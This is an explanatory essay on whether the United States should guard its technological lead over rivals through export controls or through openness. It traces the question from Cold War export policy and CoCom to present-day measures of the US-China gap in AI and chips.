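# Protecting a technological lead or staying open: the US debate over innovation races

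## What is a technological lead, and how can it be lost?

A technological lead is how far one country is ahead of another in a technology. Governments value a lead because the country in front can turn a new technology into weapons, exports and influence before its rivals can. The United States' main rival was once the Soviet Union and is now China. The technologies most in dispute today are artificial intelligence (AI) and the advanced chips that supply most of its compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems.

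American strategists have long disagreed about how to keep a technological lead. Some favour restriction, meaning any measure that limits a rival's access to technology, knowledge, people or capital. Others favour openness, which means letting goods, research, people and published work cross borders with few limits, and staying ahead by innovating faster than anyone can copy. CISAC's *Winning the great race on technology*, a commentary from a security research centre at Stanford University, reduces the choice to a footrace in which a runner can hobble the opponent or run faster. A smaller literature covers what engagement could add, meaning direct dealings with the competitor through trade, joint research or talks on shared risks.

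### Measuring a lead

In 2026 the American lead in AI was about eight months, or about 3%, or roughly fourteen to one, depending on the unit.

A lead measured in time is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores AI models on a single scale, the research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

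Measured in percentages, the American lead over China in AI performance has been shrinking, though its size depends on the scale used. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March (Business Today, 2026). In May 2023, according to the same Stanford report, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored above 1,300 points on the Arena ranking, while China's best model scored below 1,000 (Fortune, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, which uses other benchmarks, found a gap of 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3% by October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Levels on different scales are not comparable, since Stanford's figure for March is already lower than Bloomberg's for June.

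A small percentage and a lag of many months can describe the same gap. In late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 on the Epoch index and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max about 145, a gap of nine points, or 6%. Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, so nine points was nearly eight months of progress. It estimates that the best score grew only about half as fast in an earlier two-year period, when nine points would have taken more than a year. When the frontier speeds up, a follower that stays the same number of points behind is therefore fewer months behind.

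The measured lead also depends on the test, and a broad index or a demanding task is a better guide than a single ranking that a new release happens to top. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's tests of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this result as the end of the American advantage. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted seven days between the launches of OpenAI's model and Kimi K3, so on this test there was no lead in time. Kimi K3 did much worse when British and American government testers tried it on hacking tasks. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it got on average to step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models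 averaged 28.5 steps. It was also tested on 41 software flaws and never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, which the best American models did on 20 of the flaws, on average. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, observed that its preliminary score on the Epoch index lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

The United States is much further ahead in quantity of inputs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned more than 70%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese firms rent abroad, both of which are substantial. A report in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the median estimate of computing power smuggled in through 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia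 H100 processors, about a third of all the compute in China. Counting the smuggled chips would raise the Chinese share to about a tenth, which would still leave China far behind.

A country with perhaps a tenth of the leader's compute has models that trail the leader's by well under a year. Skilled engineering must explain part of this, and benchmarks that understate the gap may explain another part. The gap is also small because a follower does not have to rediscover everything the leader has found.

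### How technology reaches a rival

Spillover is knowledge or capability that reaches the follower from the leader's work, whether the follower buys it, reads it, copies it or steals it. The simplest route is a sale. In *Back & Forth 5*, a debate published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the finance scholar Macchiavelli recounts that the Dutch company ASML sold Chinese chipmakers its lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, until Washington persuaded the Dutch government to stop the sales. Making these machines is a choke point, a step in a supply chain that few firms can perform, so denying access to the machines blocks the steps that follow. After a ban, front companies can still buy the goods under a false identity and re-export them, and a firm that cannot import a chip may be able to rent time on one in another country.

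Anyone, including a follower, can read published research. An open-weight model passes on a finished product as well as the ideas behind it, because anyone may download, run and modify its trained parameters. People who study abroad, change employers or go home take with them practical knowledge that papers leave out. Investors can buy a whole company, along with its patents and engineers, and a government can make foreign firms hand over technology as a condition of entering its market. *Protecting U.S. Technological Advantage* (2022), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, lists both practices among China's methods, along with espionage and the hacking of companies and research organisations.

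Copying can be lawful, a breach of contract or theft. In AI, the dispute is over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. When Chinese models gained ground in July 2026, the Trump administration responded with threats, amid accusations of intellectual property theft, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026).

Two of these routes seem to matter a good deal to Chinese developers, if unnamed insiders are right. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Z.AI had missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. According to the same article, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more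 if it loses all access to overseas compute.

A lead can also vanish without any leak. The follower may invent things for itself, or the leader may slow down.

### The tools and the two positions

The US government has four main tools of restriction:

- Export controls require a government licence to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad; the chip rule of October 2022 is the best-known recent case.
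- Lists of barred firms apply such controls to named companies, among them the Chinese telecoms maker Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.
- Investment screening lets a government review, and if necessary block, foreign purchases of its companies or its own investors' stakes in a rival's.
- Research security covers the rules that guard publicly funded research against theft and undisclosed foreign ties.

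Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman, who answer Macchiavelli in the same debate, support export controls. They argue that China channels commercial breakthroughs into its armed forces as declared policy, so selling it advanced technology arms a potential enemy. They accept that some technology gets past the controls and that American firms lose sales. But they judge controls by whether China would have advanced faster without them, and they think it plainly would have. In their view, controls give the leader time, which it has to use to invest and innovate.

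Advocates of openness accept that some technologies need protection. The National Academies committee said so, and acknowledged that theft is real, but it was more concerned that the United States might weaken its own system of innovation while others imitate what made it strong. Research goes faster when ideas and people move freely, and the United States now produces less than a fifth of the world's scientific publications, so if it closed itself off it would miss much research it could use. The committee judged that more restrictions would probably slow American innovation more than they held back other countries.

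### A simple catch-up model

Economists have a simple model that can represent both arguments. Nelson and Phelps (1965), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion and Economic Growth*, proposed that a follower grows faster the further it is behind the frontier, because it has more left to adopt. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, restated this as an equation in which the follower's growth is the sum of its own innovation and a catch-up term proportional to the gap.

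A version in logarithms makes the arithmetic easy. Let *a* be the leader's own growth each year, *b* the follower's own growth, and *s* the share of the gap that spillovers close each year. Let *G* be the gap, the difference between the logarithms of the two technology levels; a gap of 1.0 means that the leader's level is about 2.7 times the follower's. Then

change in *G* per year = (*a* − *b*) − *sG*

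and the gap stops changing when *G* = (*a* − *b*)/*s*. Since the leader advances by *a* each year, the follower is where the leader was *G*/*a* years ago, and that is the lead in years. As long as *a* exceeds *b*, the follower never catches up and never drops out of sight. It ends up growing at the leader's pace, a fixed distance behind.

| Case | *a* | *b* | *s* | Gap *G* | Lead in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
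| No restriction | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Restriction cuts spillovers only | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.33 | 4.4 |
| Restriction also slows the leader and spurs the follower | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 3.1 |

The numbers are illustrative, not estimates. They show that a restriction can cut spillovers by a quarter, as intended, and still shorten the leader's lead. In the example, the lead shrinks only if the restriction both slows the leader and spurs the follower. If it only slowed the leader, the lead would be 4.1 years, and if it only spurred the follower, 3.6 years.

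Dividing by *a* gives the lead in years as (1 − *b*/*a*)/*s*. If the restriction cuts *s* from 0.20 to 0.15, it lengthens the lead only if the follower's own growth stays below half of the leader's. In the last row of the table, the follower's own growth is 54% of the leader's, so the restriction shortens the lead.

The two camps disagree about how restriction changes these three terms. On *s*, Girishankar and Borman write that Chinese developers pay double the market price for smuggled chips. On *b*, they reply that China's drive for self-reliance, the effort to replace foreign technology with its own, predates the present controls and would have continued without them. Macchiavelli stresses the revenue that American firms lose, which concerns *a*. He also suspects that controls push China to innovate for itself, though he grants that there is hardly any evidence on the size of that effect.

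The theory offers some support for his suspicion. In one extension that Benhabib and Spiegel sketch, a follower assigns its skilled people to imitation while the gap is wide and to original research once the gap is narrow enough. Anything that makes imitation less rewarding makes the follower switch sooner, so a cut in *s* can itself raise *b*.

These claims are harder to test because the gap adjusts slowly. At *s* = 0.15, it takes between four and five years to move halfway to its new level. Even if a restriction had no side effects, after one year the lead in the example would have grown only from 3.3 to 3.5 years, a change that the measures of AI capability described above could easily miss.

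Benhabib and Spiegel also examine a variant of the model that gives more support to restriction. In it, spillovers weaken when the follower is very far behind, perhaps because distant technologies are hard to adopt, and a follower whose own growth and capacity to absorb are too low falls behind permanently. The lead in the second row of the table would then grow without limit. Their data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 fit this variant better. But a lack of basic schooling kept countries below the threshold for catching up, and by 1995 they found only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger still below it. China as a whole is far above that threshold. It might be in a similar position to those countries in a single narrow technology where it cannot yet build the necessary machines, and the argument for choke points depends on finding such technologies.

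The model also leaves out several things that matter to strategists. It doesn't include military power, so a three-year lead in consumer software counts as much as one in missile guidance. It assumes a technology is useful as soon as a country has it, whereas the National Academies committee held that commercial and military advantage goes to whoever turns research into working products fastest. A follower that adopts quickly may get more from older technology than a slow leader gets from the newest. The model also assumes that the leader's growth is fixed, however large its lead. If being ahead makes the leader faster, as it might under recursive self-improvement (using AI to help build the next generation of AI), then *a* rises with *G*. If that effect outweighed spillovers, the gap would never settle, and even a small early advantage could keep growing.

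## How was the question argued during the Cold War and the 1990s?

From 1949 the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet Union. They eased many of these controls during détente, the period of improved relations in the early 1970s. By the mid-1970s some US officials feared that the Soviet Union was using détente as cover for a military build-up, and the Defense Department asked a task force of industrialists and officials which exports the United States most needed to stop.

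### The Bucy report

The task force answered in the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report after the chairman, Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments. The members studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics, and concluded that in all four, a country becomes more capable when it masters detailed design and manufacturing know-how. American officials were spending most of their time on sales of finished products, which passed on very little of that know-how.

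Bucy and his colleagues ranked 17 ways technology moves between countries. The highest-ranked were turnkey factories (complete plants handed over ready to run), licences that come with extensive teaching, and joint ventures. In all three, the seller's engineers keep answering questions, often for years, until the buyer can do the work alone. Commercial brochures, trade exhibits and product sales without maintenance data ranked near the bottom. The task force thought that taking a product apart rarely showed anyone how to make it. It therefore wanted the government to judge products by their own capabilities, approve most sales quickly, and stop relying on buyers' promises about how they would use them.

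The task force worried more about "keystone" equipment, the single specialised machine that completes a production line otherwise made up of general-purpose tools. This concept was an early version of the choke point.

Bucy's task force meant these controls to preserve lead time, which it called "extremely perishable". Its reasoning resembles the catch-up model. Where both countries were improving the same technology step by step, it expected the gap to narrow with or without controls. In those cases it wanted officials to compare what the follower would gain immediately from a sale with how soon it would get there anyway. Where the United States had made a breakthrough, it wanted them to refuse to release any key element, because few people understood a new breakthrough and that made it easier to protect. The task force also held that vigorous research mattered as much to lead time as controls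 did, so its report was not purely an argument for restriction.

The task force had hoped for fewer controls on products and tighter ones on know-how, which would have suited its industrial members, whose companies were tired of waiting for licences. But the controls spread. In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), the Dartmouth political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno explain that officials could sort many products into civilian and military, but the know-how behind them served both. The Defense Department used the Bucy report to draw up a list of militarily critical technologies in fifteen broad areas. By 1982 the list ran to about 700 pages, and some exporters bound by it could not read it because part of it was secret.

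### The Corson report and "security by accomplishment"

Under President Reagan, the debate extended to universities. The administration proposed stronger export controls, more work against industrial spies and a longer list of critical technologies. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), it also wanted to influence academics so that the Soviet Union would learn less from the free exchange of information. Supporters of tighter rules pointed out that Eastern bloc intelligence services prioritized collecting scientific information. They also argued that weapons increasingly depended on frontier research, so scientists could be closer to military applications than they intended.

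Many scientists feared that such controls would slow their work. In March 1982, talks between the Defense Department and the National Academy of Sciences led to a panel of 19 people under Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University. The Pentagon helped pay for the study, along with the National Science Foundation, several scientific societies and the Academy. The members came from universities, high-technology companies and past administrations. One of them, William Perry, had run research and engineering at the Pentagon and later became defense secretary.

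Intelligence officials presented secret evidence to the full panel in three briefings and met twice more with six members who had the highest clearance. The panel published its conclusions that autumn in the National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually known as the Corson report.

The panel accepted that the Soviet Union had obtained much American technology and that some of the losses had damaged national security. Intelligence officials estimated that Soviet and East European intelligence services had collected about 70% of the militarily significant technology the Soviet Union acquired, by both open and secret means. Most of the rest came from legal purchases and publications, and scientists and students accounted for only "a small percentage". None of the serious losses the panel examined had been traced to open scientific communication.

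In *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel*, Deutch, Killian and colleagues (1982), the six members with the highest clearance, reported that the evidence on universities consisted almost entirely of visitors abusing their status as guests. Some had strayed outside their agreed field of study or tried to evade travel restrictions, and a few had taken part in plainly illegal intelligence work. Others had aroused suspicion by spending too long in the library, though the subpanel remarked that most American researchers did the same on their own campuses. A government committee that screened exchange programmes formally reviewed only about 7% of them and judged that a third of those posed significant problems, or roughly one in forty of all programmes.

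This is limited evidence for openness, because the intelligence agencies had concentrated on the bigger leaks and had not looked specifically at open communication. The body responsible for studying the whole problem had received that task only in late 1981, and tracing an idea from an American laboratory into a Soviet weapon would have been very hard anyway. The panel could say with some confidence that universities accounted for a small part of the known losses, but it could not show that this was true of all losses. It acknowledged this and warned that the danger might grow as campuses took on more applied work in fields such as microelectronics.

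Corson's panel largely agreed with Bucy's about know-how. It saw little military use in published theory without the "recipe" for manufacturing, which people rarely learn from a paper and instead learn by working beside those who already know it. The panel therefore worried more about a foreign visitor who spent a year on a project than about journal articles. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people, perhaps 100,000, to sift and distribute unclassified Western publications, and the subpanel doubted that this was an effective way to acquire technology.

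The panel argued more broadly that openness helps the leading country advance. Advocates of stricter controls wanted security through secrecy, it wrote, but "security by accomplishment" might have more to offer. Scientists who can read each other's work avoid repeating it, find errors sooner and borrow methods from other fields. Restrictions would also drive the best researchers and students away from the subjects that mattered most to defence, since those would be the ones restricted. The panel's main example was the transistor. Americans shared their knowledge of transistors freely in the early 1950s, and the panel credited this with the country's great superiority in electronics and computers in later years.

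That example is stronger evidence that openness helps build a lead than that it helps keep one. By 1986 Japan had the largest share of the world market for DRAM, the standard computer memory chip. Japan was an ally, so its success was mainly a commercial problem for Washington. If the Soviet Union had used the same knowledge as successfully, free publication would have looked far more dangerous.

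In its recommendations the panel asked for no restriction on university research unless the technology met four conditions:

- It was developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It had direct military uses, or it had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
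- The United States was the only source, or any other friendly source guarded it equally well.

For a narrow "gray area" of research, the National Academy of Sciences panel suggested measures short of classification. Universities could keep citizens of certain countries out of a project, or send manuscripts to the funding agency and the publisher at the same time. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes but no power to order them.

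### Reagan's directive and its loophole

In September 1985 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It covered federally funded fundamental research, defined as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The results were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the funding agency had to classify the work, and it had to consider classification before awarding the money. Agencies could not otherwise restrict unclassified research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

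Critics saw a loophole in those last words. Export controls rest on statutes, so an agency might leave a project unclassified and still use export law to restrict what its scientists told foreigners. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, drew attention to the memorandum sent to cabinet members with the directive. The memorandum stressed that agencies kept these legal powers, but did not mention the need for openness or for caution in using them.

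The directive departed from Corson's advice by having no gray area. Research was either classified or unrestricted, which made the rule simpler and in principle more open. But the directive's exception for statutes also left open the use of export regulations for gray areas in government-funded university research, which the panel had advised against. The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns against excessive secrecy, cites the writer Harold Relyea's judgement that the directive reflected the Corson report imperfectly. NSDD-189 still made openness the normal condition of American research, and later disputes about research security start from it.

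### What CoCom achieved

The best historical test of denial is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it from 1949 to 1994 to agree on what they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. It met in Paris and was not established by treaty. Members drew up common lists of banned technology, including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery, and each government enforced the lists through its own laws.

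According to Lind and Mastanduno, CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow list of goods with clear military importance. Discipline weakened in the 1970s. A member could ask for an exception if an item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to reach the armed forces, and during détente there were thousands of such exceptions each year. The United States also asked for them. The Nixon administration let the company Bryant Grinder sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviets improve their missile guidance.

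Soviet agencies stole much of the technology they could not buy. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents worldwide were assigned to steal it, including some sixty at a consulate near Silicon Valley. The Defense Department studied documents from a KGB source code-named Farewell and calculated that the Soviet effort had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

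The most notorious breach came to light in 1987, when American analysts found that Soviet submarines had new propellers, so quiet that NATO had trouble tracking them. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, had sold computer-controlled milling equipment that ended up in a Leningrad shipyard. This was keystone equipment in Bucy's sense, and a few machines were enough to make American submarine-hunting much harder. Several allies shared this choke point, so a lapse by any one of them could weaken it. Toshiba had at first refused to sell, but Lind and Mastanduno report that it changed its mind on learning that French firms were already selling the Soviets similar machines in breach of the rules. The French excuse was that the machines were only slightly above the limit and that CoCom did not work very well.

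Export controls also strained the alliance. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the Reagan administration applied American controls to goods made in Europe to try to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their firms to ignore the order and honour their contracts. Margaret Thatcher, normally Reagan's closest ally, said that a friend had deeply wounded Britain.

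#### How much of the lead came from controls?

Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years in electronics. He had also sat on the Bucy task force, so he was in effect evaluating his own work. The department later calculated from the Farewell documents that the lead in microelectronics at about the same time was 10–12 years, which is hard to reconcile with Mountain's estimate. Neither figure separates out the effect of the controls, so the two mostly show how uncertain the department was about the size of the lead.

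Philip Hanson, whose 1981 study of Soviet technology imports Lind and Mastanduno regard as authoritative, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development, because it helped to delay it. Lind and Mastanduno accept that controls plausibly helped, but think that the way the Soviet economy worked did more to preserve the Western lead. Soviet managers risked missing their quotas if they tried a new process. They had no competitors and few suppliers, and civilian and military industry learned little from each other. By the time engineers had copied a Western plant, Western companies had moved on to newer technology. Hanson recorded one case in which Soviet plant managers made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to say that the operator should use both hands and turn it three times counterclockwise.

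This was less clear at the time. The Bucy task force believed the Soviet Union had the clear goals, skilled people and industrial base to make good use of imported know-how. Six years later, the National Academy of Sciences panel called the evidence on how well the Soviets absorbed such know-how "fragmentary and conflicting". The panel thought secrecy and weak incentives hindered them, but that a state so determined to improve its military forces might overcome these obstacles.

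The absorption argument also explains the civilian economy better than the armed forces. Soviet military industry had first call on money, equipment and talent, and it made good use of the milling machines. If the Farewell figures are even roughly right, acquired technology helped the Soviet Union close half the gap in microelectronics within ten years, which it could not have done without absorbing some of that technology. The Pentagon was campaigning for tighter controls when it produced those figures and had reason to make the losses look large. But dismissing the figures for that reason also means giving up the best evidence that a lot of controlled technology got past CoCom.

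Defenders of denial can reply that nobody competent expected CoCom to keep technology from the Soviet Union for ever. Bucy's task force wanted lead time and accepted that some technology would get through. By that standard, showing that the Soviets eventually obtained something does not prove that the controls failed, since they may have obtained it late, in small numbers and at great expense. Another National Academies study, *Balancing the National Interest* (1987), put the Western lead at five to ten years. It supported working with allies to impede Soviet acquisition while keeping Western economies and their technological base strong.

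The same study cited Defense Department estimates of the value of denying technology to the Soviet Union. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, the department estimated that access to the banned technology would save the Soviet armed forces $500 million to $1 billion a year. The United States would then have to spend an extra $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion on defence to keep up. Both ends of the second range are exactly 14.6 times the first, so the department probably multiplied its estimate of Soviet savings by a fixed number. The estimate of American spending is therefore not independent evidence of the value of denial.

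CoCom probably slowed Soviet military technology, though nobody has measured the delay well. The effect was probably greatest when its control list was short and its members agreed on the threat. The Soviet bloc was an easier target than those CoCom's successors would face, because it never accounted for more than about 10% of members' trade.

### "Run Faster" against the "Control Hawks"

China at first benefited from American policy. The United States wanted a partner against the Soviet Union, and in 1983 the Reagan administration moved China into the most liberal category for exports, alongside Western Europe and Japan. The value of approved licences for sales of controlled goods to China rose from under $375 million in 1980 to $5.5 billion in 1985, according to a review in Phenomenal World of Mario Daniels and John Krige's history of American export controls. After the killings around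 Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991, China was a possible rival instead of a useful friend.

CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996. Its members share a control list and exchange information but decide for themselves what to sell. They did not agree to target China. In *Trading with the enemy*, a history based on 199 interviews, declassified documents and leaked diplomatic cables, Meijer (2016) concludes that the United States had lost the capacity to contain China's military technology as it had once contained the Soviet Union's.

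Meijer describes two coalitions that drew opposite lessons from this. The "Run Faster" coalition wanted to narrow the controls to preserve American military superiority. In the early Cold War, the Pentagon had paid for many of the advances in electronics, which later spread to civilian products. By the 1990s, it mainly bought chips, computers and software that companies had developed for commercial markets. The coalition therefore argued that American forces would stay ahead only if American companies did.

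Companies stay ahead by spending heavily on research, and they need sales to pay for it. Daniels and Krige summarise the Clinton administration's hope as "profits in global markets that could be ploughed back into R&D". The research would produce better commercial technology, which American forces would turn into weapons and communications before anyone else could. If Washington blocked a sale that a foreign competitor could make, China would still get the product and the competitor would get the research money. On this view, a badly chosen export control weakened the armed forces it was supposed to protect. Corson's panel had defended openness in science on similar grounds, and one of its members, William Perry, was Clinton's defense secretary from 1994 to 1997.

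The chain can fail at several points. Companies can spend their profits on dividends instead of research, and the research they do fund may have no military use. The buyer's forces may also gain more from the product than the seller gains from the revenue. The Phenomenal World reviewer adds that American technology companies went to Asia largely for cheap labour, so trade moved production abroad as well as bringing in revenue. Bucy had ranked the transfer of whole factories first among the dangers.

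Alter (2025), in *U.S. Export Controls Across Time*, doubts that the Run Faster argument was new. Since the 1960s people had been arguing against controls that other suppliers would not match, and Japan had been an alternative source of advanced technology since the 1970s. Alter thinks the failures of American policy in the 1970s and 1980s had made officials more willing to listen. Alter also objects to the way Meijer treats businesses as a separate pro-trade camp, because this makes it easy to accuse anyone who opposes controls of putting profits before security. Many supporters of détente had sincerely believed that trade would make the United States safer.

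Meijer finds the "Control Hawks" mainly in Congress, with allies in think tanks and among former and career Pentagon officials. They answered that some products do military harm that no amount of revenue can offset. A fast computer can help to design nuclear warheads and missiles, and once it is in China or Russia, American officials can do little to check who uses it. The hawks could cite the Californian company Silicon Graphics, which had sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in 1996. In 1999 a House committee under the Republican Christopher Cox accused China of stealing nuclear weapon designs and warned about its use of American computers.

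The two sides fought hardest over the limit on computer speed, which officials measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). As ordinary computers get faster, a fixed limit covers more of them each year, eventually including those sold in shops. This had already happened under CoCom in the 1980s, when the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that were sold all over the world.

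In October 1995 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports and put China and Russia in the third. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to military buyers there, or above 7,000 to civilian buyers. Hawks responded in 1997, when Congress made companies give the government ten days' notice before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to those countries, so that officials could object. The administration kept raising the licence limits anyway. In 1999 they rose to 6,500 for military buyers and 12,300 for civilian ones. By January 2001 there was a single limit of 85,000, and a year later the Bush administration raised it to 190,000. Over the same period Congress tightened the rules on commercial satellites.

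The export-control threshold rose from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in a little over six years, a 27-fold increase that amounts to doubling about every 16 months. Computers were improving at close to that pace, so the government was mostly freeing for export machines that had become ordinary. Bucy's task force had recommended much the same for technologies that improve step by step. It wanted them controlled while delaying a rival was still useful, and released once the rival would soon have them anyway. The hawks objected that ordinary machines could still be dangerous, because a computer fast enough to help design a warhead in 1995 was still fast enough in 2002.

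## What have US strategy documents said since 2017?

When American governments loosened the limits on computer exports in the 1990s, many officials also hoped that trade would change China. The first Trump administration gave up that hope in its *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2017). It wrote that earlier governments had assumed commerce and membership of international institutions would turn rivals into trustworthy partners, and that for the most part "this premise turned out to be false".

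US law requires each president to send Congress a national security strategy. The strategy has no legal force, but agencies draw on it when they write rules and request funding. In these strategies and in narrower ones on technology, successive administrations have described the technological lead they want and the mix of restriction and openness they expect to produce it.

### Promote and protect

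Trump's officials wanted to defend the "National Security Innovation Base", a phrase that SpaceNews credited to the administration. It means the American network of knowledge, capabilities and people that turns ideas into products and companies, including universities, national laboratories and private firms. Reagan's 1985 directive on open research stayed in force, but universities were now part of a network the government had promised to protect.

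The officials reasoned that military technology no longer came from a separate defence sector, since the technologies in most weapon systems often began in ordinary businesses and universities. They wrote that China and other competitors stole intellectual property worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. They also objected to "largely legitimate, legal transfers and relationships" through which rivals reached American experts and chip factories. Because the police cannot stop legal transfers, the administration promised to strengthen the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies, and to tighten visa procedures. Its list of actions for protecting the innovation base did not include export controls, the main tool of the Cold War.

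The visa proposal raised a problem that later administrations also faced. The government would consider restricting science and engineering students from certain countries, "while acknowledging the importance of recruiting the most advanced technical workforce". The same student might spread American knowledge abroad or become an American inventor, and the 2017 strategy offered no way to weigh these possibilities. It also did not say how large a lead the United States should have. It explained that theft matters because free societies invent more and rivals steal to make up for the weaknesses of their own systems. Unlike the Corson panel, it did not consider whether protection might do more harm than good.

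Three years later, the same administration's *National Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2020) organised policy under two headings, "promote" and "protect". It listed thirteen actions to promote innovation, such as training scientists, raising research budgets and cutting regulation, and nine to protect the results, which this time included export controls and research security.

The White House press secretary introduced the strategy with talk of "American dominance in science and technology", but the text conceded that the United States could not lead in every part of every technology. It would lead in the highest-priority fields, work as an equal with its allies in other important ones, and manage the risks in the rest. These tiers could have helped ration effort, but the strategy listed twenty technologies alphabetically, from advanced computing to space, without assigning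 any of them to a tier. *Conspicuously Absent from the Recent U.S. National Strategy*, from the think tank R Street, similarly complained that the document lacked "any actionable strategy".

The administration's one short argument for combining the two pillars was that protecting intellectual property gives companies more reason to invest in research, and so can indirectly promote innovation. In the catch-up model, this means that cutting spillovers (*s*) would also raise the leader's own growth (*a*). That is plausible for measures against theft, because a thief pays the inventor nothing, but much less plausible for export controls, which stop a paying customer from buying. The administration used the word "protect" for both, though they may have opposite effects on American firms.

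The officials also expected America's market system to defeat "state-directed models that produce waste and disincentivize innovation", yet they warned that large, deliberate investments by China and Russia were shrinking America's lead in some fields. These claims are hard to reconcile. State direction might waste money overall and still work in a few chosen technologies, but the officials did not say so or name the technologies.

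### From two generations to "as large of a lead as possible"

The first prominent proposal to put a number on the lead came from a commission created by Congress, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Its 15 members were a bipartisan group of technologists, executives, academics and security specialists, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chairman of Google. In its final report of March 2021, the commission urged the United States to stay "at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries" in microelectronics. A generation is one step in chip manufacturing. Leading manufacturers have recently taken two or three years over each step, so the commission was asking for a lead of roughly four to six years.

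The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) wanted both to restrict China's access to technology and to speed up American innovation. According to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021), it asked the government to double research spending each year until it reached $32 billion. It also wanted Congress to tighten "choke points", mainly by limiting China's access to equipment for making advanced chips, according to a Reuters report in The Financial Express, *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* (2021) contains draft principles for the president to issue, including that controls "will not supplant investment and innovation". The commission also favoured easier immigration for skilled workers and proposed seeking a commitment directly from Russia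 and China that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

The two-generation lead in chips depended partly on foreign manufacturers. Axios noted that Intel was the only US company still pursuing the most advanced chip manufacturing, and that it was struggling to keep up with Samsung of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan. In remarks reproduced by the consulting firm WestExec, Bob Work, the commission's vice-chairman and a former deputy defense secretary, warned that the United States might find itself two generations behind if China absorbed Taiwan, 110 miles from its coast. No export control could prevent such a loss, and the commission recommended rebuilding chip manufacturing in the United States.

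In a September 2022 speech published by the White House, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected aiming for a fixed lead. He said export policy had rested on a "sliding scale", under which a lead of about two generations was enough. He thought circumstances had changed, and he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies, including the most advanced chips.

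Under a sliding scale, the limit on what a rival may buy rises with the frontier, much as the computer limits did in the 1990s. If each generation of chips doubles performance, a two-generation rule always lets the rival buy chips with a quarter of the best chips' performance. If the government freezes the limit instead, the best permitted chip falls to an eighth of the frontier after one more generation and to a thirty-second after three. Sullivan did not specify a frozen limit, but a government that wants the largest possible lead has no reason to raise the limit just because its own firms advance. The government issued its chip rule in October 2022, three weeks after Sullivan's speech.

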